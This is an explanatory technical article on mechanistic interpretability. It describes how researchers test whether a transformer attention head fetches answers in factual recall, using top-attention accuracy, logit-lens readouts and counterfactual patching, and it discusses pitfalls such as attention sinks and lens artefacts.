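# Testing the role of an attention head in factual recall: top-attention accuracy, logit-lens readout and counterfactual patching

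## What an attention head does and what it means to fetch a value

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. It moves information from earlier words in a text to the word the model is currently processing. When a model answers a factual question, some heads seem to fetch the answer from wherever the model holds it and move it to the position where the model predicts the next word. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks, have three common ways of checking whether a particular head does this. They look at where the head attends, translate its output into words, and replace that output with one from a different prompt to see whether the model's answer changes.

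The example throughout is the prompt "The apple is in Box C, the cat is in Box D ...", and the right next word is "apple". It simplifies a task that *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) used to study how models keep track of objects. The original prompts had seven boxes labelled with random letters, so guessing among the objects would be right 14% of the time. LLaMA-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta, was right 66% of the time. In both versions, the opening names each object before its box, and the unfinished sentence names the box before the object. A model therefore has to look up what is in the box, because it can't succeed by finding the longest matching stretch of earlier text and continuing it.

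### From tokens to a prediction

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector at each position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's original vector and everything that earlier layers have added at that position.

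A layer contains a set of attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on each position separately. Only the heads move information from one position to another. In the example, the last token is "the", which carries no information about the apple, and an MLP at that position can use only what is already there. Any information about the apple at the last position must therefore have come through a head.

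After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix called the unembedding. This gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Because the final vector is a sum, each logit is a sum too. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes this sum with one term for every head, one for every MLP and one for the original token, so we can speak of a single head's contribution to the answer "apple". Most models rescale the final vector before the unembedding, so the terms add up to the logit only if we treat the scale as fixed.

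### The output of a single head

Elhage and colleagues describe a head's work in three steps. For a head at the final position, $n$, let $x_j$ be the residual stream that the head receives at position $j$.

1. The head multiplies each $x_j$ by a matrix $W_V$. The product is the value vector for that position.
2. It adds up the value vectors of all positions up to $n$, each multiplied by an attention weight $A_{n,j}$.
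3. It multiplies the total by a second matrix, $W_O$, which brings the result back to the size of the residual stream.

In one line, the head's output is

$$h_n = \sum_{j \le n} A_{n,j}\; W_O W_V\, x_j .$$

The attention weights come from two further matrices. $W_Q$ turns the vector at the final position into a query, $W_K$ turns the vector at each source position into a key, and the weight depends on how well the query and the key match:

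$$A_{n,j} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_Q x_n)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right).$$

Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The softmax makes every weight positive and makes the weights sum to one. (Both formulas leave out bias terms, and $x_j$ stands for the vector after the rescaling that precedes each layer.)

The four matrices fall into two pairs. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ affect only the attention weights, so they set where the head reads. They form the query-key (QK) circuit. $W_V$ and $W_O$ affect only the vector that each position supplies, so they set what the head writes. They form the output-value (OV) circuit. "Reading" and "writing" are shorthand for multiplication and addition. For a given attention weight, a source position contributes the same vector whichever position the head writes to.

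Elhage and colleagues found an odd consequence of this in very small models. If one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The head reads "keep" from the position of "in" or "at", and in either case its output raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay".

The split carries over to the logits. If $u_{\text{apple}}$ is the part of the unembedding that scores the token "apple", then position $j$ adds, through this head,

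$$A_{n,j} \times \left(u_{\text{apple}} \cdot W_O W_V\, x_j\right)$$

to the logit of "apple". Some invented numbers show why both factors matter. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.7 on the position of "apple", and the second factor there is 5. That position then adds 3.5 to the right answer. A different head with the same weight and a second factor of −5 takes 3.5 away. On a plot of attention weights the two heads look exactly alike.

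Plots of attention weights are popular because they are easy to read. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) describes the QK circuit as already legible and the OV circuit as opaque, since nothing forces any single number in a value vector to correspond to something a person could name. The OV circuit is also a bottleneck. A head typically works in 64 or 128 dimensions, between a tenth and a hundredth of the width of the residual stream, so it can copy only a small part of the information at a position. What it copies from "apple" might be the word's identity or only the fact that it is a singular noun.

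### Where the answer is and what it is

The word "value" has two senses here. A value vector is the vector that a head computes at each source position, including the positions of commas. The value token is the token in the prompt that answers the question, in this case "apple". The term "value-fetching head" uses the second sense and refers to a head that attends to the answer's position and copies the answer's identity to the final position. Prakash and colleagues named these heads "value fetchers".

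Something has to direct a value-fetching head to the right object. The head cannot search for the object tagged with the letter C, because the letter comes after "apple" in the text and a position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. The vector at "apple" therefore cannot contain the C. Prakash and colleagues found that LLaMA-7B tracks the order of the objects instead. Other heads pass the right object's place in the list to the value fetchers' queries. Information about where the answer is, as opposed to what it is, is called address information.

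The address takes another form when the value comes after the text that identifies it. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) examines the model Qwen3-4B-Base on prompts that give some sentences, each followed by a label, and then ask for the label of a new sentence. Since each label follows its sentence, about twenty heads in the middle layers can copy the sentence's class into the label's position. About ninety heads in higher layers then attend to the labels whose stored class matches the new sentence, and copy those labels. The class serves as the address and the label as the value, and both are at the same position. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) similarly distinguishes two roles for the surrounding words, which can supply the answer themselves or steer attention towards the token that does.

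All of this concerns in-context facts, which the prompt states. The model learns stored facts, such as which country Paris is in, during training and holds them in its weights, so the prompt may contain no value token. Retrieving the two kinds of fact seems to depend on different mechanisms. In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026), disabling the heads that retrieve answers from the prompt badly damaged that retrieval but left recall of stored facts almost intact.

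### Three claims in one

A head fetches the value if three conditions hold: it reads from the value token, it writes the value's identity into the final position, and the model's answer depends on what it writes.

Top-attention accuracy tests whether the head reads from the expected token. It is the share of prompts on which the head's largest attention weight falls on that token. The logit-lens readout tests what the head writes by applying the unembedding directly to the head's output and ranking the vocabulary by the resulting scores. Counterfactual patching tests whether the model's answer depends on that output. The researcher runs the model on a matched prompt with a different right answer, puts the head's output from that run into the original run, and measures how the answer changes.

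These tests are standard in the field. Ferrando and colleagues list attention patterns, logit attribution (a close relative of the readout) and activation patching as the common techniques for finding which components perform a task. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave a similar set of tools to an AI agent that assigns roles to heads, and they also ran a version of each test on the value fetchers of LLaMA-7B.

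It would be convenient if one test could stand in for the others. None can, because each claim can hold while another fails.

A head can read from a token and write almost nothing. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measured the length of each vector that goes into a head's output in BERT, an earlier transformer from Google. BERT's heads put very large weights on the separator token that marks the end of a passage. But the token contributed little, because its vectors were short and tended to be shortest where the weight was greatest (a rank correlation of −0.69). The heads probably put weight there because the softmax makes the weights sum to one, even when there is nothing to fetch. A head can also write something other than the identity of the word it reads. In models slightly larger than their toy ones, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads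 that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words.

A head can write "apple" without reading from the token "apple". An earlier head could have copied the word to a later position, such as the full stop, and the head under test could have read it there. Experiments can test whether this happens. In the box task, evidence from Prakash and colleagues suggests that LLaMA-7B reads the object directly from the object's token. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) reports something similar for the prompt "My dog's name is Pepper. What's my dog's name?". In the late layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, blocking the answer's attention to "Pepper" removed 59% of the benefit of having the fact in the prompt, while blocking its attention to "dog" in the question removed none.

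A head may also write the right word without the answer depending on it. Several heads may write the same word, so removing one makes little difference. Later components also sometimes compensate for a change to an earlier one, which hides what the earlier one was doing. Ferrando and colleagues describe cases of this "self-repair".

Conversely, the answer can depend heavily on a head that never writes the value. This failure is the easiest to overlook, because a causal effect looks like the strongest evidence. Prakash and colleagues showed it with heads they call Position Transmitters, which feed the value fetchers. Their first prompt had a book in Box A, a cup in Box B and a computer in Box C, and asked about Box C. The second had a document in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z, and asked about Box X, so the right answer was "document". Patching the Position Transmitters' output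 from the first prompt into the second pushed the model towards "cross". The patch carried the position, third in the list, and the value fetchers then read the object at that position. It cannot have carried the word "cross", because the first prompt doesn't contain it.

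## Top-attention accuracy: does the head look at the value?

To compute a head's top-attention accuracy, the researcher runs the model on $N$ prompts and counts the hits, meaning the prompts on which the head's largest attention weight at the final position falls on the value token:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\arg\max_{j} A^{(i)}_{n,j} = v_i\right].$$

Here $v_i$ is the position of the value token in prompt $i$, and the bracket equals 1 when the two positions match and 0 when they don't. Haklay and colleagues used this form of the score on LLaMA-7B's value fetchers, with 500 box prompts. The test takes little compute, because one run of the model per prompt gives the attention weights of every head.

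A head can have high top-attention accuracy without retrieving anything, and it can have low accuracy for reasons unrelated to the facts in the prompt. Most of the effort goes into choosing the prompts and deciding which tokens count.

### Ruling out fixed habits

A head has different attention weights at each position, so the researcher first chooses which position's weights to examine. For a value-fetching head, this is the final position.

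The order of the facts matters just as much. If the question were always about the first box, a head that always attends to the second token would score 100% without using the question. Four versions of the running example are enough to detect such a head. The table gives the token with the largest weight for three invented heads: one that fetches the value but makes a mistake, one that always attends to the first object, and one that always attends to "apple".

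| Facts, in order | Box in question | Value token | Fetching head | First-object head | "Apple" head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| apple in C, cat in D | C | apple | apple | apple | apple |
| apple in C, cat in D | D | cat | cat | apple | apple |
| cat in D, apple in C | C | apple | cat | cat | apple |
| cat in D, apple in C | D | cat | cat | cat | apple |
| **Accuracy** | | | **3 of 4** | **2 of 4** | **2 of 4** |

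Both habits score 50%, which is the right chance level for two boxes because a head that picks one of the two objects at random also scores 50%. A head that picked any token at random would score about 6%, since the prompt has 18 tokens if each word and punctuation mark is one token. That baseline is too low, because many heads might attend more to nouns than to commas for reasons unrelated to the question. With the seven boxes of the original task, picking one of the objects at random gives 14%.

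Four prompts are also far too few. A head that attended most to one of the two objects at random would get at least three of the four right 31% of the time. With 500 seven-box prompts, a head that attended most to a random object would score between about 11% and 17% in 95% of experiments, so a score of 30% would be clear evidence that the head favors the correct object.

Shuffling detects only heads that attend to the same place whatever the question is. A head can use position in other ways without being detected. Prakash and colleagues found that LLaMA-7B identifies the right object by its place in the list, but that place changes with the question.

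Tests on long documents use the same idea. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a short statement (the "needle") in unrelated text and asked the model about it. They put the needle at ten evenly spaced depths, in texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. When the text is ordinary prose that the researcher can't rearrange, a correction for distance can partly substitute for moving the target. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) divides the attention on a token by the head's average attention to tokens at the same distance. A result of 1 means that the head attends to the token as much as its distance alone would predict.

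### Attention sinks

In most models, a simple count would give nearly every head a poor score, because the largest weight often falls on the first token, which is usually a marker that opens the text and has no meaning of its own. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. As with BERT's separator tokens, the likely cause is that a head's attention has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a measurement by Qiu and colleagues on a model with 15 billion parameters, in which the first token received 46.7% of the attention on average across layers and 83% in one layer.

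The usual remedy, which Haklay and colleagues built into their attention tool, is to drop the marker and rescale the other weights to sum to one. Suppose a head puts 0.60 on the marker, 0.20 on "apple" and no more than 0.05 on any other token. The head misses before the correction, but afterwards "apple" has the largest weight, at 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.50. Rescaling doesn't affect top-attention accuracy, since dividing all the weights by the same number can't change which is largest, but it does affect scores that use the size of the weight.

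Models that don't add a marker can still have a sink. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) describes an experiment that swapped the marker with the token at the 16th position. The marker still drew heavy attention in its new place, and so did the ordinary token that was now first, although the strength varied between models. In the running example the first word is "The", so excluding it doesn't remove a value token. If the prompt began with "Apples are in Box C", the value token would be in the sink's position, and a head that attended there only because it had nothing to read could be counted as correct. According to *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026), models that combine two types of layer show the sink at the first position only in layers that attend to the whole text, not in layers that attend to a sliding window of recent tokens.

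Dropping the sink can make a nearly inactive head appear to attend strongly to the value. Suppose a head puts 0.97 of its attention on the marker, 0.01 on "apple" and spreads the last 0.02 evenly over the rest of the prompt. After the correction, "apple" is the top token with a third of the remaining weight, though the head barely attended to it. Wu and colleagues found that when a model made up an answer instead of finding the needle, its retrieval heads tended to attend mainly to the first tokens of the text. A researcher who drops those tokens without recording their weight would miss this sign of failure.

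### Answers longer than one token

Many answers are longer than one token, so the expected token changes as the model writes. Prakash and colleagues avoided this problem by using only single-token objects. Wu and colleagues instead score each step of the answer separately and take the share of the needle's tokens on which the head succeeds. A head that succeeds on nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9.

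Looser rules accept attention to any part of the relevant passage. Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, hid sentences of the form "The secret passphrase is" followed by five random characters, and counted a hit when the largest attention weight fell anywhere in the sentence. This rule counts a hit even when the head attends to the word "passphrase" rather than the code. Because that word also appears in the question, a head that only matches repeated words could pass.

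The choice of target can greatly change which heads score highly. In one task from *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, the model had to give the number of the document that supported a claim. Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2025) scored each head on whether it attended to the document number, which was the answer, and separately on whether it attended to any token of the supporting text. Across all heads, the two sets of scores had a cosine similarity of 0.08 in Llama 3 and 0.07 in Mistral, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no overlap. The heads that attended to the evidence were therefore almost entirely different from those that attended to the answer. Someone looking for value-fetching heads needs the strict version, with the answer itself as the target.

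### Average attention and the retrieval score

A common variant averages the weight that the head puts on the value token instead of counting hits. *Mechanistic Attention Guidance for Agent Memory Refinement* (2026) scores heads by their attention from the last token of the prompt to the relevant part of an AI agent's stored notes, and keeps the top five. *DySCO* (2026) also picks heads by the attention between a question and its context.

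Top-attention accuracy and average attention weight can rank heads in opposite orders. Suppose that on every prompt one head puts 0.35 of its attention on the value and less than 0.10 on anything else, while another puts 0.40 on the value and 0.45 on the wrong object. The first head has an accuracy of 100% and an average weight of 0.35. The second has an accuracy of zero but a higher average weight of 0.40. If the second head copies whatever it attends to, it will promote the wrong answer more than the right one, so accuracy is the better measure in this case.

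The count can mislead as well. A head that puts 0.06 on the value and just over 0.055 on each of the other 17 tokens has perfect accuracy, but its output is close to an even blend of the whole prompt. Each position adds to a logit in proportion to its attention weight, so the average weight on the value is a better measure of how much the head could contribute, while the count is a better measure of whether it selects the right token. It makes sense to report both.

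Wu and colleagues' retrieval score adds a condition. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) states the rule for one step of the answer, which can be written as

$$s = \mathbf{1}\!\left[\,j^* \in \text{needle} \;\text{ and }\; x_{j^*} = \hat{y}\,\right], \qquad j^* = \arg\max_j A_{n,j},$$

where $x_{j^*}$ now stands for the token at the position with the largest weight, and $\hat{y}$ is the token that the model generates. In other words, the head must attend to the needle, and the token it attends to must be the one that the model produces next.

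This makes the retrieval score depend on how often the model answers correctly, which for LLaMA-7B was 66% of the time on the seven-box prompts. If the sentence about the right box counts as the needle, a head that attended to the value on every prompt would have a top-attention accuracy of 100% but a retrieval score of at most 66%, because the model generates something else on the other prompts. The lower figure could reflect a fault in a different part of the model.

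The score does not measure what the head writes, although the extra condition makes it look like a test of copying and Wu and colleagues describe it as the frequency of "copy-paste" behaviour. A head that attends to "apple" and writes nothing still gets the maximum score if other heads supply the word.

Cutoffs also differ. Wu and colleagues call a head a retrieval head if it scores above 0.1, which only about 3% to 6% of heads did in the models they studied. Zhao and colleagues accept any score above zero, which would add a quarter to half of all heads in Wu and colleagues' models. A cutoff of 0.1 is reasonable in a text of thousands of tokens, where chance is close to zero, but would be meaningless in the box task, where chance is 0.14 or more.

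Such choices can substantially change the list of heads. Bayram compared his count of hits with a stricter score based on the attention from the tokens of the correct answer back to the needle. In OLMo-2-7B, the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.54. Of all the heads that either method picked, both picked 47% in OLMo-2-7B and only 22% in Qwen2.5-7B. Still, disabling the 87 heads that the simple count picked in OLMo-2-7B cut the model's accuracy on the needle task from 100% to zero, while disabling 87 random heads had no effect. Attention scores seem good at finding a group that contains the important heads, but much less reliable for judging whether any one head is important.

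### The retest of head 2.6

A retest of one head's published label illustrates this. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied how Pythia models complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". In the 160-million-parameter model, Pythia-160M, they labelled head 6 of layer 2 a previous-token head, which attends to the token just before the current one and copies information from it. In this task, that helps later heads detect that a name has appeared twice.

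When Haklay and colleagues gave the head to their AI agent, the agent's experiments didn't consistently show this pattern. The researchers then ran the same calculation as before on 150 texts from the Pile, a large collection of ordinary writing, with the previous token as the expected token. That token received the largest attention weight in only 42% of cases.

The label still has some basis despite that figure. In a text of 100 tokens, a head with no preference would attend most to the previous token about 1% of the time, so head 2.6 clearly favors the previous token. The original label also came from a circuit found with 70 name-completion prompts, and a head can behave more regularly on one kind of sentence than on text in general. But "previous-token head" sounds like a description of what the head does everywhere, and it was wrong for most of the cases in the retest. Haklay and colleagues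 conclude that a single label becomes ambiguous when a head shows its pattern on only some inputs.

The count also leaves out how the head behaved in the other 58% of cases, where it may have put nearly as much weight on the previous token as on the top one, or almost none. Average attention would distinguish these possibilities. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, uses it for previous-token heads in four sizes of Pythia, including the 160-million-parameter one. His score is the average weight from each token to the one before it, or the proportion of the head's attention that goes there. Trott cautions that this attention pattern is necessary but not sufficient for calling a head a previous-token head, and the same caution applies to every score of this type.

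### A large weight can move very little

Top-attention accuracy measures only the result of the QK circuit. Measurements on a model that controls a robot from images and written instructions indicate how much the metric can miss.

*Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) reports that in the second of the model's 18 layers, the marker at the start of the text received 78% of the attention, averaged over heads, and the words of the instruction received 11%. But the marker's value vector had a length of only 0.73, while the median length for the words was 6.19. Multiplying attention by length gives about 0.57 for the marker and 0.69 for the words. This comparison is rough because it uses a median length and the vectors of different words can partly cancel. Still, the words could contribute as much as the marker with about a seventh of the attention.

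The content of the vector matters as well as its length. A head that always attended to the value token but copied only its grammatical number would have a top-attention accuracy of 100%, but it would not help the model choose between "apple" and "cat". Some methods, such as the one in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, therefore score heads by what they write.

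## Logit-lens readout: does the head write the value?

The logit-lens readout scores a head by converting its output into a ranking of words. If the head writes the value "apple", that word should rank at or near the top.

### From whole states to a single head

The logit lens first appeared in a 2020 blog post as a way to examine the whole residual stream. It applies the model's last two operations, the final rescaling (called normalisation) and the unembedding, to the residual stream after an earlier layer, as if the model had stopped there. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a transformer computes its answer gradually, across its layers, so a partial answer may be readable before the last one.

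*Darkness Visible* (2026) tracks such partial answers through a 12-layer model. On one prompt, "moon" overtakes "planet" only in layer 10 (counting from 0). Over 204,800 tokens, the lens's top word was correct 3% of the time after layer 0, 11% after layer 6 and 23% after layer 8.

To examine one head, the researcher puts the head's output in place of the whole residual stream:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record $h_n$, the head's output at the final position.
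2. Apply the model's final normalisation to $h_n$.
3. Multiply by the unembedding, which gives one score for each token in the vocabulary.
4. Rank the tokens by their scores.

The head's output has to be recorded after it is multiplied by $W_O$. Before that step, the vector has too few dimensions for the unembedding, which takes a vector as wide as the residual stream.

If "apple" ranks high when the logit lens is applied to one head's output, that head wrote it, whereas a high rank in the whole residual stream could come from any earlier component.

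### The choice of scale

Many current models use a form of normalisation that *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes as

$$N(z) = \frac{\Gamma z}{r(z)}.$$

Here $r(z)$ is the root mean square of the numbers in $z$, and $\Gamma$ multiplies each number by a factor learned in training. Since $\Gamma$ is the same for every input, we can merge it into the unembedding, as *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) does. The merged vector for a word $w$ is $\tilde{u}_w = \Gamma^\top u_w$.

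The scale $r$ depends on the vector it is computed from, so the researcher has to choose between the head's own output and the final residual stream of the same run. This choice doesn't affect the ranking, because dividing all the scores by one positive number can't reorder them, but it can greatly change their sizes. If the numbers in the final stream have a typical size of 10 and those in the head's output have a typical size of 0.5, the head's own scale makes every score 20 times larger than the final stream's scale does.

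Using the final stream's scale keeps the scores in the same units as the model's real logits, and the contributions of all the components add up to those logits. This makes it the right scale for comparing heads or reporting how much a head adds.

Older models such as GPT-2 also add a constant vector after the rescaling. This vector doesn't come from any head and can change the ranking, so it is best to drop it.

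### Scoring the readout

With the final stream's scale, a word's score is the head's direct logit attribution for that word:

$$\text{DLA}_w = \frac{\tilde{u}_w \cdot h_n}{r}.$$

The score is a dot product, and it is large when the head's output points in the direction the unembedding associates with the word. Since $h_n$ is a sum over source positions, the score is also a sum, with one term for each position.

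Suppose the running example had a third object: "The apple is in Box C, the cat is in Box D, the book is in Box E. Box C contains the". The table gives invented figures for one head. Each entry is a position's attention weight multiplied by what that position would add to the logit if it had all the attention. For instance, the position of "apple" would add 5 to the logit of "apple", and its attention weight is 0.6, so the entry is 0.6 × 5 = 3.0.

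| Source position | Attention weight | Added to "apple" | Added to "cat" | Added to "book" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| apple | 0.6 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| cat | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| book | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| all others | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Total** | **1.0** | **2.8** | **1.9** | **0.5** |

The head's output favors "apple", and nearly all of that support comes from the position of "apple" itself. If the contribution of 3.0 had come from a full stop instead, the head would have been reading a copy that an earlier head had written there.

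Now suppose that "fruit", which isn't in the prompt, gets 3.1, and that every other word in the vocabulary gets less than 2.8. Whether the head passes depends on the score. By top-1 accuracy over the full vocabulary it misses, because "fruit" ranks first. By top-5 accuracy it scores a hit, and it also scores a hit if the researcher ranks only the three candidate answers. For a set of $N$ prompts, each of these accuracies has the form

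$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\operatorname{rank}(w_i) \le k\right],$$

where $w_i$ is the right answer to prompt $i$, and the ranking covers either the whole vocabulary or the candidates alone. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) uses the full-vocabulary version with $k = 1$ to score whole residual-stream states. As with attention, the prompts have to vary the answer, or a head that writes "apple" every time would pass.

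Ranking the right word first in the full vocabulary is much stronger evidence than ranking it first among a few candidates. A random ranking would put the right word first once in 50,000 prompts with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, but once in three with three candidates. A head can pass the candidate test with "apple" in 20,000th place if "cat" and "book" rank lower. But a head can also fail the full-vocabulary test for trivial reasons. "Apple", "apples" and "apple" without a space before it are usually separate tokens, and any of them can rank above the one the researcher expected. When the answer is longer than one token, the readout can test only the next token.

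The raw attribution also needs a comparison. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a head that adds 2.8 to every object's logit gives "apple" a score of 2.8 without helping the model choose it over the other objects. In the example, the useful figure is the lead of 0.9 over "cat". *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) computes a similar difference by unembedding each head's output at the last token and subtracting the true answer's logit from the logit of a false answer given in the prompt.

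Percentages are the least reliable way to report a readout. A softmax over the three totals gives "apple" 66%. Applying the head's own scale and the earlier factor of 20 changes the totals to 56, 38 and 10, which gives "apple" more than 99.99%. Both percentages are what the model would predict if the head's output were the entire residual stream, not probabilities it actually assigns.

Splitting the score by position can also find heads that an attention test would miss. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* gives the example of a head that has an attention weight of only 0.08 but writes 1.3 towards the answer. Attention-based methods would rank it below a head that attends more but writes less.

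### The name movers of GPT-2 small

The best-known head-level check of this kind comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). They studied GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads, on the name-completion task that Tigges and colleagues later gave to Pythia. For example, the right next word after "John and Mary were at the store, and John handed a drink to" is "Mary". They found three heads in layers 9 and 10 that directly raised the logit of "Mary" relative to "John". On average, these heads put 0.59 of their attention on the right name. They guessed that the heads copy whatever name they attend to, and called them name mover heads.

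To test the guess, they plotted the dot product of the head's output with each name's unembedding vector against the attention the head gave that name. They did this for both the right name and the wrong one, summing the attention to the wrong name's two appearances. Over 500 samples, the correlation was above 0.81. The more a head attended to a name, the more strongly it tended to write that name.

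Some of that correlation comes from how contributions are calculated. A position's contribution is its attention weight times a second factor, so the points will fall near a rising line whenever that factor is positive and fairly steady. The plot therefore tests whether this holds across names and sentences. That is the right test for a claim about copying, and a head that copied only the grammatical number of a name would have failed it. But the plot can't show how much the heads matter to the answer. The researchers also left out the final normalisation, so the dot products aren't in units of logits. They report that attempts to approximate it were complicated and gave similar correlations.

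Their second check took the head's attention out of the experiment. They recorded the residual stream at each name after the first MLP and multiplied it by the head's OV matrix, as if the head had attended to that name alone. They then applied the final normalisation and the unembedding, and counted how often the name came out among the top five tokens. Wang and colleagues call this share the copy score. Over 1,000 samples, it was above 95% for all three name movers and below 20% for an average head. (Two other heads had high scores for writing *against* the names they attended to.)

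The copy score tests what the head's weights tend to do with an input from the bottom of the model. By layer 9, the vector at "Mary" has passed through many more layers, so the copy score complements a readout of the head's actual output but can't replace it.

### What a failed readout means

When "apple" ranks 30,000th in the readout, the head does not raise "apple" *directly*, but it may still carry the word. Because the residual stream is a sum, the head's output reaches the unembedding intact, and direct logit attribution measures this direct route exactly once the scale is fixed. It does not measure the routes through later heads and MLPs, which read the residual stream through their own matrices and need not use the unembedding's directions.

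Early heads are the most likely to fail for this reason. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) notes that early states are still close to the input token, and that only final states map directly to vocabulary scores. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. It attributes this to "representational drift", in which different layers represent the same feature differently.

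Drift may be a smaller problem for single components than for whole states. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, moved the outputs of individual MLP neurons to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. Their evidence is from neurons, so attention heads could differ.

Heads that carry address information should fail the logit-lens test at any depth. The Position Transmitters in LLaMA-7B pass on something like "third in the list", which doesn't correspond to any object's name. The readout still produces a complete ranking because it can be computed for any vector, so a researcher who looks only at the top few words may find a pattern in noise. Researchers can guard against this by reading the same head on prompts with different objects. If the top words don't change to match the objects, they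 aren't evidence that the head writes the value.

A head can also carry the value in a form that a later layer has to decode. For example, it might copy the identity of "apple" in a code that only a later MLP converts into the direction for the output word. This head fits the definition of a value-fetching head, but the readout fails. A successful readout is therefore more informative than a failed one, because a top rank for "apple" on many prompts is hard to explain by chance, while a head that fetches the value can still produce a low rank for several reasons.

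### Lenses that correct for depth

The tuned lens adds a linear map at each layer that converts the residual stream into a form the unembedding can decode. Each map is trained to reproduce the model's final predictions as closely as possible. In *Darkness Visible*, this raised top-1 accuracy after layer 6 from 10.8% to 19.0%. The gain disappeared by the last layer, as one would expect, because the residual stream there is already in a form the unembedding can decode.

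A lens trained on the model's predictions can learn to output an answer when the vector contains only a feature correlated with that answer. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, observed that the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the output on prompts where the model works through unspoken intermediate steps. Such a lens could make it look as if a head wrote "apple" when the head supplied only a clue.

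The same objection applies to the one lens built specifically for heads. In *Attention Lens*, Sakarvadia, Khan and colleagues (2023) trained a separate map for each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads to match the model's whole output distribution from that head's output. Together the maps have about 5.5 billion parameters, compared with roughly 160 million in the model, and took about 14,000 GPU-hours to train.

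The results look richer than the plain unembedding's, but they also suggest why the lens is a poor test of value fetching. With a prompt about correcting grammar, one head's top 50 words were mostly punctuation and function words. When the prompt ended with an order to print "Nazi" instead, the list included that word along with "German", "Holocaust", "Reich" and "Berlin". This could mean that the head writes the word, that it writes the topic, or that the lens has learned which words go together. Sakarvadia and colleagues had not yet evaluated the lenses quantitatively, and suspect that a better training objective would tie the head's output to the model's input instead of its prediction.

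Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, measure effects instead of fitting predictions. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, starts from a question about cause: if the residual stream at layer $\ell$ changed slightly, how would the final layer's residual stream change, at that position and later ones? They average the answer over many positions and 1,000 prompts to get one matrix per layer:

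$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

In this formula, $h$ is the residual stream, not a head's output. The J-lens multiplies a vector by $J_\ell$, then normalises and unembeds it. When $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the J-lens is the ordinary logit lens.

In principle, the method extends to a head by replacing $\tilde{u}_{\text{apple}} \cdot h_n$ with $\tilde{u}_{\text{apple}} \cdot J_\ell h_n$. The new score includes routes through later layers, which direct logit attribution ignores. But it averages their effects over ordinary text, so it measures the usual effect of such an output, which may differ from the effect on the prompt being tested.

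Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to heads through their weights, looking for heads whose OV circuits amplify the J-lens's word directions and keep the words distinct. They then disabled the top 1% of heads by this measure, which they call broadcast heads. In the layers most affected, 67% of the J-lens's top 25 words stayed in the top 25, compared with 86% when they disabled random heads in the same layers. The model's most likely next token changed at 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads. So some heads seem to move words between positions with little immediate effect on the output, and a plain readout could easily miss them. But like the copy score, this measures what a head can copy, not what it wrote on a given prompt.

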